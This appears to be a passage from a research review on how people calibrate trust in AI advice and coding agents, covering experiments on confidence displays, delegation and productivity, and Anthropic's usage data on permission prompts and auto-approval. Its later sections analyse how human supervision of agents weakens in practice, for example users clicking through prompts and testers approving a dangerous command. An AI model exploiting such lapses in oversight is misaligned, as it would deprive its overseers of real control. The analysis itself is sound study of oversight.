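*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how often people in a simulated trivia task relied on an answer introduced by various phrases. The task used no real model output.

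| Phrase before the answer | Share who relied on it |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I would answer it's" | 68% |
| "I am sure it's" | 84% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences, such as 52% for "pretty sure" and 68% for "fairly sure", could be chance. The drop to 4% is far too large to be chance. If a system is right 80% of the time but hedges every answer this way, people would reject nearly all of its correct answers along with its wrong ones.

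Whether a system expresses doubt in the first person may also matter. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes an experiment by Kim and colleagues (2024) in which "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers more than the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." did. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites the same experiment, along with one by Xu and colleagues, as evidence that reliable expressions of uncertainty can improve trust, satisfaction and accuracy. Reliability matters because a hedge helps only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

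### When the confidence points the wrong way

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw advice from an "AI" labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change their answer. The "AI" was a script that gave the right answer to 10 of the 20 puzzles. People in a pilot study had solved about 26% of the puzzles without help.

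The confidence level matched the answer on eight puzzles (high for a right answer or low for a wrong one), did not match on seven, and was medium on the remaining five.

| Measure | Confidence fitted the answer | Confidence was reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy over answering alone | 20 points | 2 points |
| Appropriate reliance (share of responses) | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Giving up a right answer for wrong advice, relative to keeping it | 0.14 | 0.46 |
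| Staying wrong despite right advice, relative to correcting the answer | 0.54 | 6.29 |
| Perceived usefulness (1 to 4) | 2.21 | 2.09 |

In the third and fourth rows, a value above 1 means the mistake was more common than the correct response. Confident wrong advice did harm, but most people who had started with the right answer kept it. The larger failure was under-reliance, as people mostly ignored correct advice given with low confidence.

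Fregosi and colleagues call the first set of puzzles calibrated and the second miscalibrated, using the terms in an unusual sense. Their definition counts every confident wrong answer as miscalibrated, but even a perfectly calibrated system is sometimes confidently wrong. They compared confidence that was high for every right answer and low for every wrong one with confidence that was the reverse. Real systems fall between the two, so improving a system's calibration would probably make a smaller difference than the 18 points they found.

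The puzzles also differed between the two sets, and everyone saw them in the same order, so some of the difference may come from how hard the puzzles were.

Participants rated advice as slightly more useful when the stated confidence fitted the answer, and the paper suggests that they sensed the mismatch when it didn't. Another possible explanation is that they recognised some right answers when they saw them. The confidence label had a much larger effect, with usefulness ratings averaging 2.48 for high-confidence advice and 1.87 for low-confidence advice. A developer who judges a confidence display by how useful people find it would therefore be tempted to make the system sound more confident.

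### Confidence in a word, a step or a whole answer

A single confidence figure for a whole answer can hide one doubtful claim among several sound ones. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether more detail helps. In their study, 192 people with degrees but no medical job answered eight hard medical questions with the help of fixed responses from GPT-4o mini, half of which were wrong. One group saw no confidence information. The others saw either one uncertainty figure for the whole response, a figure for each argument for or against it, or each word shaded by its token probability. Participants could open the response's links or search the web before choosing between two possible answers.

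Shading individual words raised agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%, with similar increases for right answers (from 83% to 89%) and wrong ones (from 52% to 57%). Because half the answers were wrong, the gains and losses cancelled out, and accuracy was 65% with the shading and 66% without it. In Guo and colleagues' terms, people relied on the AI more but did not discriminate better between right and wrong answers. Neither of the other displays significantly changed agreement or accuracy.

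The step-by-step display reduced how much people checked. The share of answers for which they opened a link fell from 56% to 32%, and the share for which they searched the web fell from 34% to 25%. Much of the checking they skipped was probably unnecessary, although the drop looks like over-reliance. People with this display searched for 34% of the wrong answers, about the overall rate in the group without confidence information, but for only 16% of the right ones.

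The experiment can't show that the level of detail caused these differences, because the word-level figures came from token probabilities and the others from asking the model, and each group saw a different kind of graphic. The researchers chose this design because it reflects how developers present uncertainty at each level. They also didn't select answers for which the confidence was accurate, so accuracy may have failed to improve partly because the model was often confident when wrong.

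The step-by-step display is partly an explanation, since it gives arguments for and against the answer. Explanations have had mixed results. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) cites a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues as evidence that explanations increase reliance. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), sources worked better, reducing reliance on incorrect answers and increasing it on correct ones. This is probably because a source gives the reader evidence from outside the model, while an explanation comes from the same model that may have made the mistake.

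The same paper warns that sources presumably won't help if they are junk or the links are broken. But a broken link can be a useful clue. One of Villavicencio and colleagues' participants took some broken links as a sign that the AI had made a mistake.

### Warning people about a system's limits

Warning people before they start work takes less effort than showing a confidence figure with every answer. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested such a warning on 418 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant judged 15 AI predictions about whether a skin mark was melanoma. Each prediction came with a melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was likely to be, and a map of the parts of the image that most influenced it. Participants rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy from 0 to 100. Those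 who estimated accuracy best could earn a bonus of £1.50.

Participants received one of five introductions. One had no examples, and three had examples of confident predictions, unconfident ones or both. The fifth had both kinds of example and a warning that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening an image could greatly change the prediction.

The clearest difference was between the first and last groups. Unexpectedly, people who received the warning trusted the predictions more, with an average rating of 73 against 67, and estimated the accuracy about 6 points higher. The researchers then measured how far the ratings were from six benchmarks of the system's performance, such as its accuracy on the cases shown. The two groups differed significantly on three benchmarks for trust and four for estimated accuracy.

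The paper concludes that disclosing limitations can affect calibration, but the warned group had also seen examples that the first group hadn't. A fairer test compares the warned group with the group that saw both kinds of example without the warning, and these two groups did not differ significantly. So there is little evidence that the warning itself had an effect. By contrast, Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Metzger and colleagues in which disclaimers about a language model's limitations reduced over-trust.

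The particular set of 15 cases that people saw explained about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their trust was, while the introduction explained about 3%. The paper takes this as a sign that people noticed differences in the quality of the predictions.

However, changing the cases also changes the accuracy that people's trust ratings are compared with. Suppose everyone rates every prediction 70. They will all look perfectly calibrated on a set where the AI is right 70% of the time, and 20 points off on a set where it is right 50% of the time. The set would then explain all the variation in calibration, even though nobody had noticed a difference in accuracy. The ratings themselves are a better guide to what people noticed, and the set explained only about 6% of the variation in trust. People may have noticed something, but much less than the 31% suggests.

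Ventura and colleagues found no evidence that calibration improved over the 15 cases. This was a weak test of learning because participants never saw the correct diagnoses. The statistical models meant to track calibration over time also failed to give reliable estimates. Other experiments test whether people learn when they do see outcomes.

### Why the results differ

Accuracy improved greatly in Fregosi and colleagues' experiment but not in the other two that measured it. Much of this difference comes from what each team compared. Fregosi and colleagues measured the gain over working alone, and every group that saw the AI's advice also saw a confidence label, so their 20-point gain includes the value of the advice itself. Villavicencio and colleagues found no gain when they compared people who saw the same answers with and without confidence information, a comparison closer to what a principal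 choosing a display wants to know.

According to Fregosi and colleagues, Vodrahalli and colleagues found that making an AI appear more confident than it was could improve people's decisions. This seems to contradict the case for accurate confidence, but the two are compatible if people give good advice too little weight. Exaggerated confidence then offsets that error, and helps as long as the AI is usually better than the person it advises. It would do harm where an agent's confidence estimates are already too high and the principal believes them.

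Whether a display appears to increase reliance can also depend on the measure used. In Villavicencio and colleagues' experiment, shading words raised agreement without significantly reducing checking, while the step-by-step display reduced checking without raising agreement. Neither significantly changed people's stated confidence in the AI's answers. A study that recorded only one of these measures would have missed the effect of at least one display.

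Finally, the way giving feedback affects people's trust in a system can depend on the task. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026) reports three experiments. In the first, participants who redrew the boxes around objects in photographs trusted the system less, and thought it less accurate, than those who only marked its output as right or wrong. Telling participants that the system was learning from their corrections made no significant difference. In the other two, participants adjusted which words best identified the topic of a text, and more detailed feedback did not lower their trust or their estimate of the system's accuracy.

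Participants thought the system got worse over time in the photograph task and better in the text tasks, although its accuracy never changed. Honeycutt and colleagues had expected a difference because redrawing a box corrects an error, while choosing words brings the system closer to the user's own view. The tasks also differed in other ways, such as whether they used images or text. But the result suggests that an engineer who regularly repairs an agent's patches could come to underrate it, while a manager who edits its pricing reports might not.

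### From single answers to delegated work

In most of these experiments, a person judged one short answer at a time and could read all of it. But an agent may take 50 actions on a job, each with its own confidence, and the principal will rarely read them all. The closest evidence on this situation comes from a study by He and colleagues, cited by Villavicencio and colleagues. It found that showing people the steps of a language model's work made them more critical but also overloaded them, and performance did not improve.

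The participants also had little at stake. Steyvers and colleagues paid a fixed $5 or $8 regardless of how good the estimates were, and wrong answers about melanoma or logic puzzles harmed nobody. People who would suffer from a failure might check more carefully, but they might also have tighter deadlines and check less, so the direction of the bias isn't obvious.

Agreement is also a poor measure of trust. Villavicencio and colleagues gave people two answers to choose from and didn't record what they would have chosen alone, so someone who guessed would agree with the AI half the time. Fregosi and colleagues recorded a first answer, which shows when advice changed someone's mind but not whether trust was the reason. Ventura and colleagues instead asked people how much they trusted each prediction but never had them act on it. The ratings of trust and accuracy were so closely correlated (0.87)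 that participants may not have distinguished between them.

None of these experiments measured how people use confidence to choose among several ways of delegating, such as restricting the agent's access or giving it a smaller job. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez proved that calibrated confidence may not be enough even for a simple choice between accepting and rejecting.

The error rate is unrealistic too. In two of the experiments, the AI was wrong on half the questions, which gave people constant reason to stay alert. An engineer whose agent succeeds 97% of the time will see about one broken patch in 33. An experiment with 8 or 20 questions can't show whether she would still be reading the confidence figure by then.

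## Experiments on how people learn what an agent can do

An engineer who has used an agent for a month has seen which of its patches worked, but she has to generalise from those jobs to judge how it will do on a new one. People tend to generalise about AI systems as they would about other people, which misleads them when a system's strengths don't follow the same pattern as a person's.

### What people infer from one answer

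*Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) reports an experiment in which people estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how the model had answered a different question and could revise their estimate. The 18,972 responses cover questions from 79 test tasks, on subjects such as law, business and reasoning.

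For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, the answer to one didn't change people's estimates for the other. To find pairs where it did, the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to predict when people would change their minds. It predicted an average chance of change of 46% after a wrong answer and 32% after a right one. For example, if a model answers an easy question about colour correctly, people learn little about whether it can answer a hard chemistry question, but if it gets the easy question wrong, they are likely to doubt it on the hard one too.

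Few people who fail easy questions can answer hard ones, so it is reasonable to expect a person who answers a hard question to answer easy ones too. That inference is less reliable for a language model. People who saw a correct answer to an economics question became more confident that the model could do basic arithmetic, but Llama-2 got that economics question right and the arithmetic wrong.

Generalising this way can make a more capable model worse to use. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a model that can do only arithmetic and another that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A user who understands the first model's limits asks it only arithmetic questions and gets no wrong answers. If she concludes that the second model can do all mathematics and asks it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, a third of its answers will be wrong.

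The researchers also scored how well people's expectations would fit eight models of the time, so these results are now mainly of historical interest. The score is higher when people are confident in right answers and doubt wrong ones, and wrong answers count for more when mistakes are more serious. GPT-4 scored best for a user who relies on any answer with at least a 50% chance of being right (0.569), but worst for a user who requires 99% (0.379, against 0.392 for Alpaca, a much weaker model). Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can create false confidence when the stakes are high.

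The evidence for that conclusion is weak. At the 99% threshold, the score almost entirely measures people's average doubt about wrong answers. People would have given such answers a little over a 60% chance of being right with either model, and the score does not account for GPT-4 producing fewer of them. The expectations also came from BERT's predictions, not from people who had used GPT-4.

### Assuming that AI finds the same things hard

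In *Human Learning about AI*, Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) study a form of this mistake that they call human projection, in which people assume that what is difficult for a person is also difficult for an AI. They measured the difficulty of 414 school mathematics problems by the share of people who got each one wrong. ChatGPT 3.5 solved 82% of the problems and people solved 67%, but ChatGPT's success on a problem was unrelated to how difficult people found it. Although the model is long out of date, its age matters less than it would in a test of capability, because the experiment needed only a system whose failures didn't follow the human pattern.

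Participants predicted whether ChatGPT, or a randomly chosen person, would solve a given problem. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who had failed the problem, the predicted chance of success fell by 6.5 points for a person and 3.2 points for ChatGPT. The correct drop for ChatGPT was about zero. Participants then saw a result on another problem. A failure lowered their expectations more if people found that problem easy, and a success raised them more if people found it hard.

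In a second experiment, 117 participants spent 60 rounds choosing whether an AI or a person should solve a problem, and learned whether each choice had succeeded. People solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones, while the AI solved 66% of each. Participants then decided who should do ten more problems of each kind. Giving the easy ones to people and the hard ones to the AI would produce 14.4 correct answers on average, compared with 13.2 for giving everything to the AI.

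When the AI had a name and appeared to type its answers, 34% of participants gave it everything and 55% chose the best split, compared with 15% and 73% when the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box". Dreyfuss and Raux prove that someone who fully projects human difficulty onto the AI will never settle on the best split, because they expect an AI that beats people on hard problems to beat them on easy ones too. Most participants chose the best split, so their projection was either partial or weak enough for experience to correct.

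The researchers also ran a field experiment with Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. They showed 905 current or expecting parents some of its real mistakes. These answers were equally useless, but some were more understandable than others. If a parent asks which brand of car seat to buy, for example, advice on where to install the seat is a more understandable mistake than advice on baby food.

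Parents who saw the odder mistakes lowered their estimates of Dewey's performance by 80% more than those who saw the understandable ones. They were also less likely to choose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles (39% against 49%). Later, 1.3% of them used the chatbot, compared with 3.3% of the other group, a difference of about nine people. Dreyfuss and Raux consider this an overreaction because Dewey's answers are mostly very useful, but the parents had seen only failures and had little way of knowing that.

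A more recent experiment found no such effect. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) had 577 people use an AI to make diagrams, with errors in 10%, 30% or 50% of cases. People used the AI less when it made more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. This may be because the experiment measured use, while the clearest evidence for projection concerns beliefs, which can change without changing what someone does. People may also care less about how easy a diagram would be for a human to make when they can see that it is wrong.

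People project human preferences, as well as human abilities, onto AI. In *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025), participants predicted what GPT-4o would choose when making economic decisions on a user's behalf. On average, their predictions were much closer to people's choices than to GPT-4o's. Someone who lets an agent spend money could therefore mispredict what it will buy even if they judge its competence correctly.

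### Carrying a belief from one task to the next

The same agent may write code and book flights. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) measured how a belief formed on one task affects the next.

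In one experiment, 240 people in the United States did ten rounds of each of three tasks, in varying order, with a simulated AI assistant. The assistant was right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. In each round, participants either answered themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the AI's chance of being right next time.

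Participants whose estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next with an estimate about 3 points higher, or about 4 in an alternative analysis. Some of this could come from people who are optimistic about AI in general, although the main analysis allows for differences between participants. The AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted the starting estimate, but not after controlling for the participant's own estimate of that accuracy. This suggests that experience on one task affected expectations for the next through the impression it left.

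Biswas and colleagues treat any carry-over as irrational because the three tasks are unrelated, which seems too strict. The participants knew that one system was doing all three, and a system that is good at one thing is often good at others. Some carry-over is sensible until participants have seen the new task, so the experiment shows that carry-over happens but not that 3 points in 10 is too much.

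Within a task, beliefs moved in the right direction but too slowly. To work out how far they should have moved, the researchers asked each participant in advance how one right or wrong answer would change their estimate. The replies show how firmly the person holds the belief, expressed as a number of imaginary past observations. The correct change after each outcome is then

change in belief = (outcome − current belief) ÷ (imaginary observations + real observations so far)

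where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the real observations include the new one. Suppose someone starts at 70%, holds that belief as firmly as if it came from ten observations, and then sees the AI get three answers out of ten right. They should end at 50%. Participants moved about half as far as the formula requires, so this person would end at 60%, although the AI's true accuracy is 30%.

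The estimate of one half depends on participants' answers to hypothetical questions, and many of these answers were inconsistent. The strictest analysis used fewer than half of the 7,200 rounds, but looser rules gave nearly the same result, with movements between 47% and 49% of the correct size.

Participants who thought the AI was more accurate let it answer more often, while those who were more confident in themselves let it answer less often. The two effects are similar in size when the analysis includes both, although the paper describes belief about the AI as the main driver. For someone who delegates half the time, believing the AI is 10 points more accurate raises the rate to about 55%, and being 10 points more self-confident lowers it to about 46%. An engineer may therefore stop delegating because she has become more confident in her own work, even though her opinion of the agent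 hasn't changed.

People's starting beliefs also differed. They were about 8 points higher for each extra point on a five-point scale of general trust in automation. People who knew more about AI also started out more optimistic. When people update slowly, such differences can last well beyond ten rounds.

These participants saw the correct answer every time, which is better feedback than most principals get. An engineer who merges a broken patch may find out only weeks later, or never.

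### Losing trust and regaining it

Algorithm aversion, a term from a 2015 paper by Dietvorst and colleagues, is people's tendency to abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes. According to Biswas and colleagues' summary of this work, a few visible errors can reduce trust more than the evidence justifies and make people avoid algorithms that outperform the alternative.

Trust can fall faster than it rises without any bias. Suppose an engineer expects an agent to succeed 80% of the time because it has succeeded on eight jobs out of ten. Another success raises her estimate to 82%, while a failure lowers it to 73%, and she then needs four successes in a row to return to 80%. If she expects the agent to succeed 97% of the time, each failure takes about 32 successes to make up for. She learns more from an error than from a success because she expected success. This could also explain why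 the people in Vafa and colleagues' study changed their minds more often after wrong answers.

Aversion is a mistake when trust falls further than this, or when the person turns to a worse alternative. The slow updating that Biswas and colleagues found does not rule out overreaction to failures, because their main analysis pooled successes and failures. People could underreact on average and still give too much weight to a failure. A small change in belief may also change what someone does if they were already close to the point where delegating stops being worthwhile.

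Some failures reduced trust more than others, as the parenting chatbot's mistakes showed. Neither Dreyfuss and Raux nor Biswas and colleagues varied how confident the AI sounded when it failed, so their experiments don't show whether confident errors reduce trust more than hedged ones, as a principal might expect.

Recovering trust may also take more than a return to good performance. Fike, Wang and Bashir (2026), in *Trust and Calibration in AI-Mediated Decision Support Under Conditions of Risk*, describe work by De Visser and colleagues, who found that people lose trust in automation at a different rate and in a different way than they gain it, and that an apology or explanation may help restore it. People may also blame a failure on a temporary outside cause and keep relying on a system that is still unreliable. An apology from an agent carries the same risk, because it can restore trust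 without improving the next patch.

Fike and colleagues reviewed six studies of AI advice in risky situations to see whether people who say they trust a system less also rely on it less. They concluded that falls in reported trust do not consistently lead to matching falls in reliance. This conclusion rests mostly on an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024), the only one of the six studies that deliberately introduced AI errors. Trust fell modestly in that experiment, reliance fell less, and people continued to over-rely on the AI. Another of the six found that describing a decision as risky affected stated trust more than reliance, but that study didn't involve errors.

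However, people who come to trust an agent less but rely on it as much as before aren't necessarily making a mistake. Given the engineer's payoffs, for example, a lower estimate of an agent should change what she does only if it crosses one of her thresholds.

### Supervising an agent's plan and its actions

In the experiments so far, people mostly judged single answers. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) instead studied an agent that plans a task and then carries it out with tools. The 248 participants used it for six simulated everyday tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking a flight. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, so its success rates are out of date.

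The agent first wrote a plan in numbered steps, then turned each main step into one action. One group of participants could edit the plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps. A second group could supervise the actions by approving each one, giving feedback or specifying a different one. A third group could do both, and a fourth could do neither. After each stage, participants said whether they trusted that stage to lead to a correct outcome.

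The researchers chose three tasks for which the agent's plan was flawed and three for which it was sound. Participants who couldn't edit the plans trusted about 87% of the flawed ones and about 87% of the sound ones. All the plans looked plausible, and participants could not tell which were flawed. Letting people edit the plans did not improve the calibration of their trust, and worsened it for one task.

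These figures somewhat overstate how badly people judged the plans, because the researchers compared trust with their own rating of each plan rather than with the outcome. The credit card plan was flawed, but the fully automatic agent still completed the task 78% of the time. The plan for a trip to Japan was sound, but the agent succeeded only 6% of the time because it usually chose an unsuitable itinerary. Someone who trusted both plans counts as wrong about the first and right about the second.

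The table gives the share of participants in each group whose task ended correctly.

| Task (quality of the agent's plan) | Fully automatic | Supervised the actions | Edited the plan | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency exchange (flawed) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Credit card payment (flawed) | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| TV repair booking (flawed) | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Alarm setting (sound) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
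| Flight booking (sound) | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Trip planning (sound) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Involving people helped when they controlled the stage that contained the mistake. In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed a transaction. Only people who were allowed to edit the plan could fix this, and few did. In the trip task, the mistake came during execution, so supervising the actions helped but editing the plan didn't.

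When the plan was already good, as in the alarm task, people who edited it often made it worse, and success in that task fell significantly. On average, the group that both edited plans and supervised actions succeeded 2 percentage points more often than the fully automatic agent, which is not a significant difference. This group also took longer, and the researchers paid them for an extra ten minutes on a study meant to last thirty. Editing plans made the work more frustrating and mentally demanding, and supervising actions took more effort.

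A principal who wants to intervene only where the agent is likely to be wrong has to recognize flawed plans, which these participants couldn't do. They had little reason to look hard, since a good plan or a correct result earned them only £0.05. They were also new to the agent. Someone who had seen it drop the second transaction several times would probably learn to split that step. He and colleagues suggest matching the kind of involvement to the task and the user, which also requires knowing where the agent tends to fail.

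### Whether the agent saves time

The engineer also needs to know whether delegating a job is better than doing it herself. In a METR trial, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) found that skilled developers could be wrong about this even after months of practice (*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*).

The trial involved 16 developers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. They listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and the researchers randomly allowed or prohibited AI use on each task. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with a built-in agent, and the Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. These were leading tools between February and June 2025.

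| Estimate of how AI changed the time per task | Change |
|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | −39% |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured result | +19% |

After finishing the tasks, the developers estimated that AI had reduced the time they took by 20%, but it had actually increased it by 19%. The 95% interval for the increase runs from 2% to 39%, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, but the developers' estimate is well outside the interval. Doing the tasks had changed their estimate by only 4 percentage points. One likely reason is that developers see how long a task takes with AI but never see how long the same task would have taken without it.

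Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Many of the factors were specific to the setting, in which developers worked to high standards on large, mature projects they knew very well. Becker and colleagues say the result doesn't show that AI is useless in other work or that later models won't help. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) reports that people also overestimated the benefits of AI on easy everyday tasks.

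AI may no longer slow developers down. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero difference.

METR considers these figures unreliable. More developers refused to take part because they didn't want to do half of their work without AI, and a cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also put people off. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One developer said he avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Some also ran agents while doing other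 work, which made it hard to tell how long a task had taken.

METR thinks the trial probably understates the benefit of AI, because the missing developers and tasks are the ones with the highest expected gains. That holds only if developers can tell which tasks AI will speed up. Their estimates in the first trial were too high on average, but that doesn't show whether they ranked the tasks correctly. The man with the 20-hour tasks may well have been right about them. METR believes AI was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for how much.

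Without a good experiment, much of the evidence comes from asking people. In a survey published in May, METR (2026) found that respondents' median estimate was that AI had made them three times as fast. Respondents also thought it had raised the value of their work by a factor of 1.4 to 2. METR gives reasons to doubt that the gains are so large. Its own staff reported the smallest increase in value of any group, and METR thinks this may be because they had in mind the earlier gap between perceived and measured gains.

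## How people supervise agents in practice

An engineer at work decides for herself what to approve, edit or stop, often many times an hour, whereas in an experiment the researcher decides which of these participants can do. Companies that run agents record what users approve and interrupt, and developers report in surveys whether they trust an agent's work and whether they check it. The records and survey answers often seem to conflict, partly because people can rely on an agent without trusting it, and partly because the answers depend heavily on how the question is worded.

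### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) provides the most detailed usage figures. It covers Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and 998,481 actions that agents took through Anthropic's API, which other companies use to build products on its models. The researchers could follow whole sessions in Claude Code but saw only individual actions through the API. For privacy reasons they could not read the underlying data, so Claude classified how complex each task was and whether a person was involved.

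By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can turn on full auto-approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used it in about 20% of sessions, and people with 750 sessions used it in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users (a turn is the agent's work between a user's message and its next stop).

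The agent stopped to ask questions more often than users interrupted it. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. About 35% of its stops were to offer a choice between approaches, and 11% were to get approval before acting.

Anthropic suggests that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but warns that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask needless questions. Complex tasks contain more choices to ask about, so an agent could ask more often on them without being better at recognising when it is about to go wrong. A better test would be whether the runs in which it asked were the ones that would have failed without an answer.

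On the API, people were involved in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes labeled actions as having human involvement when they had none. Only 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible, which makes light supervision easier to justify. But an agent takes many actions per job. If each action had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a job of 100 actions would have a 55% chance of including at least one irreversible action.

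### Better supervision or less care

Anthropic thinks that experienced users, instead of approving every step, now watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. The rise in interruptions counts against another explanation, that these users got tired of the approval prompts and stopped paying attention, since inattentive users would have little reason to interrupt.

Some of that rise may come from greater use of auto-approval, though. A user who approves every action can stop the agent by refusing one, while a user on auto-approval has to interrupt. Suppose the only effect of experience was to raise the share of sessions on auto-approval from 20% to 40%. For interruptions to rise from 5% to 9% of turns, users would have to interrupt about 1% of turns in manual sessions and 21% in auto-approved ones. That is a very large difference, so something else probably changed too. Experienced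 users may pay closer attention, or they may give the agent harder tasks that need more input, as Anthropic acknowledges.

Many interruptions also had nothing to do with catching mistakes. Users supplied missing context or corrections in only 32% of them, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If experienced users interrupt for the same mix of reasons, they supply missing context or corrections this way in about 3% of turns.

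The most experienced users are also an unusual group. The figures cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. People who disliked the agent would have stopped using it long before that, so the rise in auto-approval may partly reflect who kept using the product rather than a change in anyone's trust.

Several measurements would help to separate the two explanations.

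| Measurement | If users supervise better | If users become less careful |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the agent's faulty actions that users stop | Steady or rising with experience | Falling with experience |
| Timing of interruptions | Soon after the agent goes wrong | Late, or unrelated to its mistakes |
| Use of auto-approval | Mostly on work that is easy to test or undo | On all kinds of work alike |

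Approval and interruption rates can't show whether the work users let through was sound, because they don't record which actions were faulty. To measure how well users' trust is calibrated, researchers would have to identify the faulty actions, either by planting faults or by tracing later repairs to their cause. They would also have to follow the same people over time on tasks of similar difficulty.

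### Do agents get less autonomy than they can handle?

Anthropic also claims that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. Its main evidence is that the longest turns have become longer. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 25 minutes in October 2025 and more than 45 minutes by January 2026. This threshold rose smoothly across model releases, so Anthropic infers that better models can't be the only cause and that existing models could already have done more.

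A smooth rise is weak evidence for this, because users may switch to each new model gradually or take weeks to find out what it can do. The longest turns also got somewhat shorter after mid-January, while the number of users was growing quickly.

Anthropic then compares these turns with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 has a 50% time horizon of nearly five hours. Even turns at the one-in-a-thousand cutoff lasted only about 42 minutes. But METR's figure is the time a person would need, while the 42 minutes is how long the agent ran. If the agent works seven times as fast as a person, a 42-minute turn covers 4.9 hours of human work, about the same as METR's estimate. Anthropic says that the figures are not directly comparable, and adds in a footnote that it doesn't attempt to reason across them. Yet it concludes in the main text that together they suggest people give models less latitude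 than the models can handle.

The engineer needs 94% before she leaves a patch unchecked, so a 50% success rate is too low a standard for how much autonomy an agent can handle. Many requests are small, so the median turn of about 45 seconds doesn't show that users are holding the agent back.

The best evidence that agents can handle more autonomy than people give them comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But the agent also improved over those months, so it would have needed less help even if people had been giving it the right amount of autonomy all along. Agents may well be able to handle more autonomy on work that is easy to test and undo, but these figures don't establish it. To test the claim, a company could randomly vary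 how much supervision similar tasks receive and compare the results.

### Approving commands and rejecting plans

How carefully people supervise seems to depend on what they are asked to approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026), users approve 97% of permission prompts for individual actions but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Anthropic takes the first figure as a sign that many users click through the prompts without reading them.

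The approval rate alone can't show whether users review commands carefully. If 3% of commands deserve to be refused, a perfectly careful user will approve 97% of them, but so will someone who refuses 3% at random. Approving without reading can also be reasonable. Suppose one command in 1,000 would do 400 units of damage, and reading the prompt closely catches half of these commands. Reading then prevents an average of 0.2 units of damage per prompt, a hundredth of the effort, measured in the same units, that the engineer puts into checking a whole patch. Reading is worthwhile only if it takes almost no effort or the possible damage is much greater.

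An experiment that Anthropic commissioned provides more evidence of inattention. Most of the paid professional testers approved a clearly dangerous command when one appeared during a coding session.

The 97% approval rate also excludes actions that didn't trigger a prompt. As of June, 62% of users had at some point turned the prompts off or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off. People therefore refused less than 3% of all the agent's actions.

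Anthropic had an interest in this result, because the post argues for replacing most of the prompts with an automated check. In February, the company had described experienced users who auto-approve as actively monitoring the agent, and in August it described people who approve by hand as clicking reflexively. These descriptions could both be right, since they concern different users, but each supports a product with fewer prompts.

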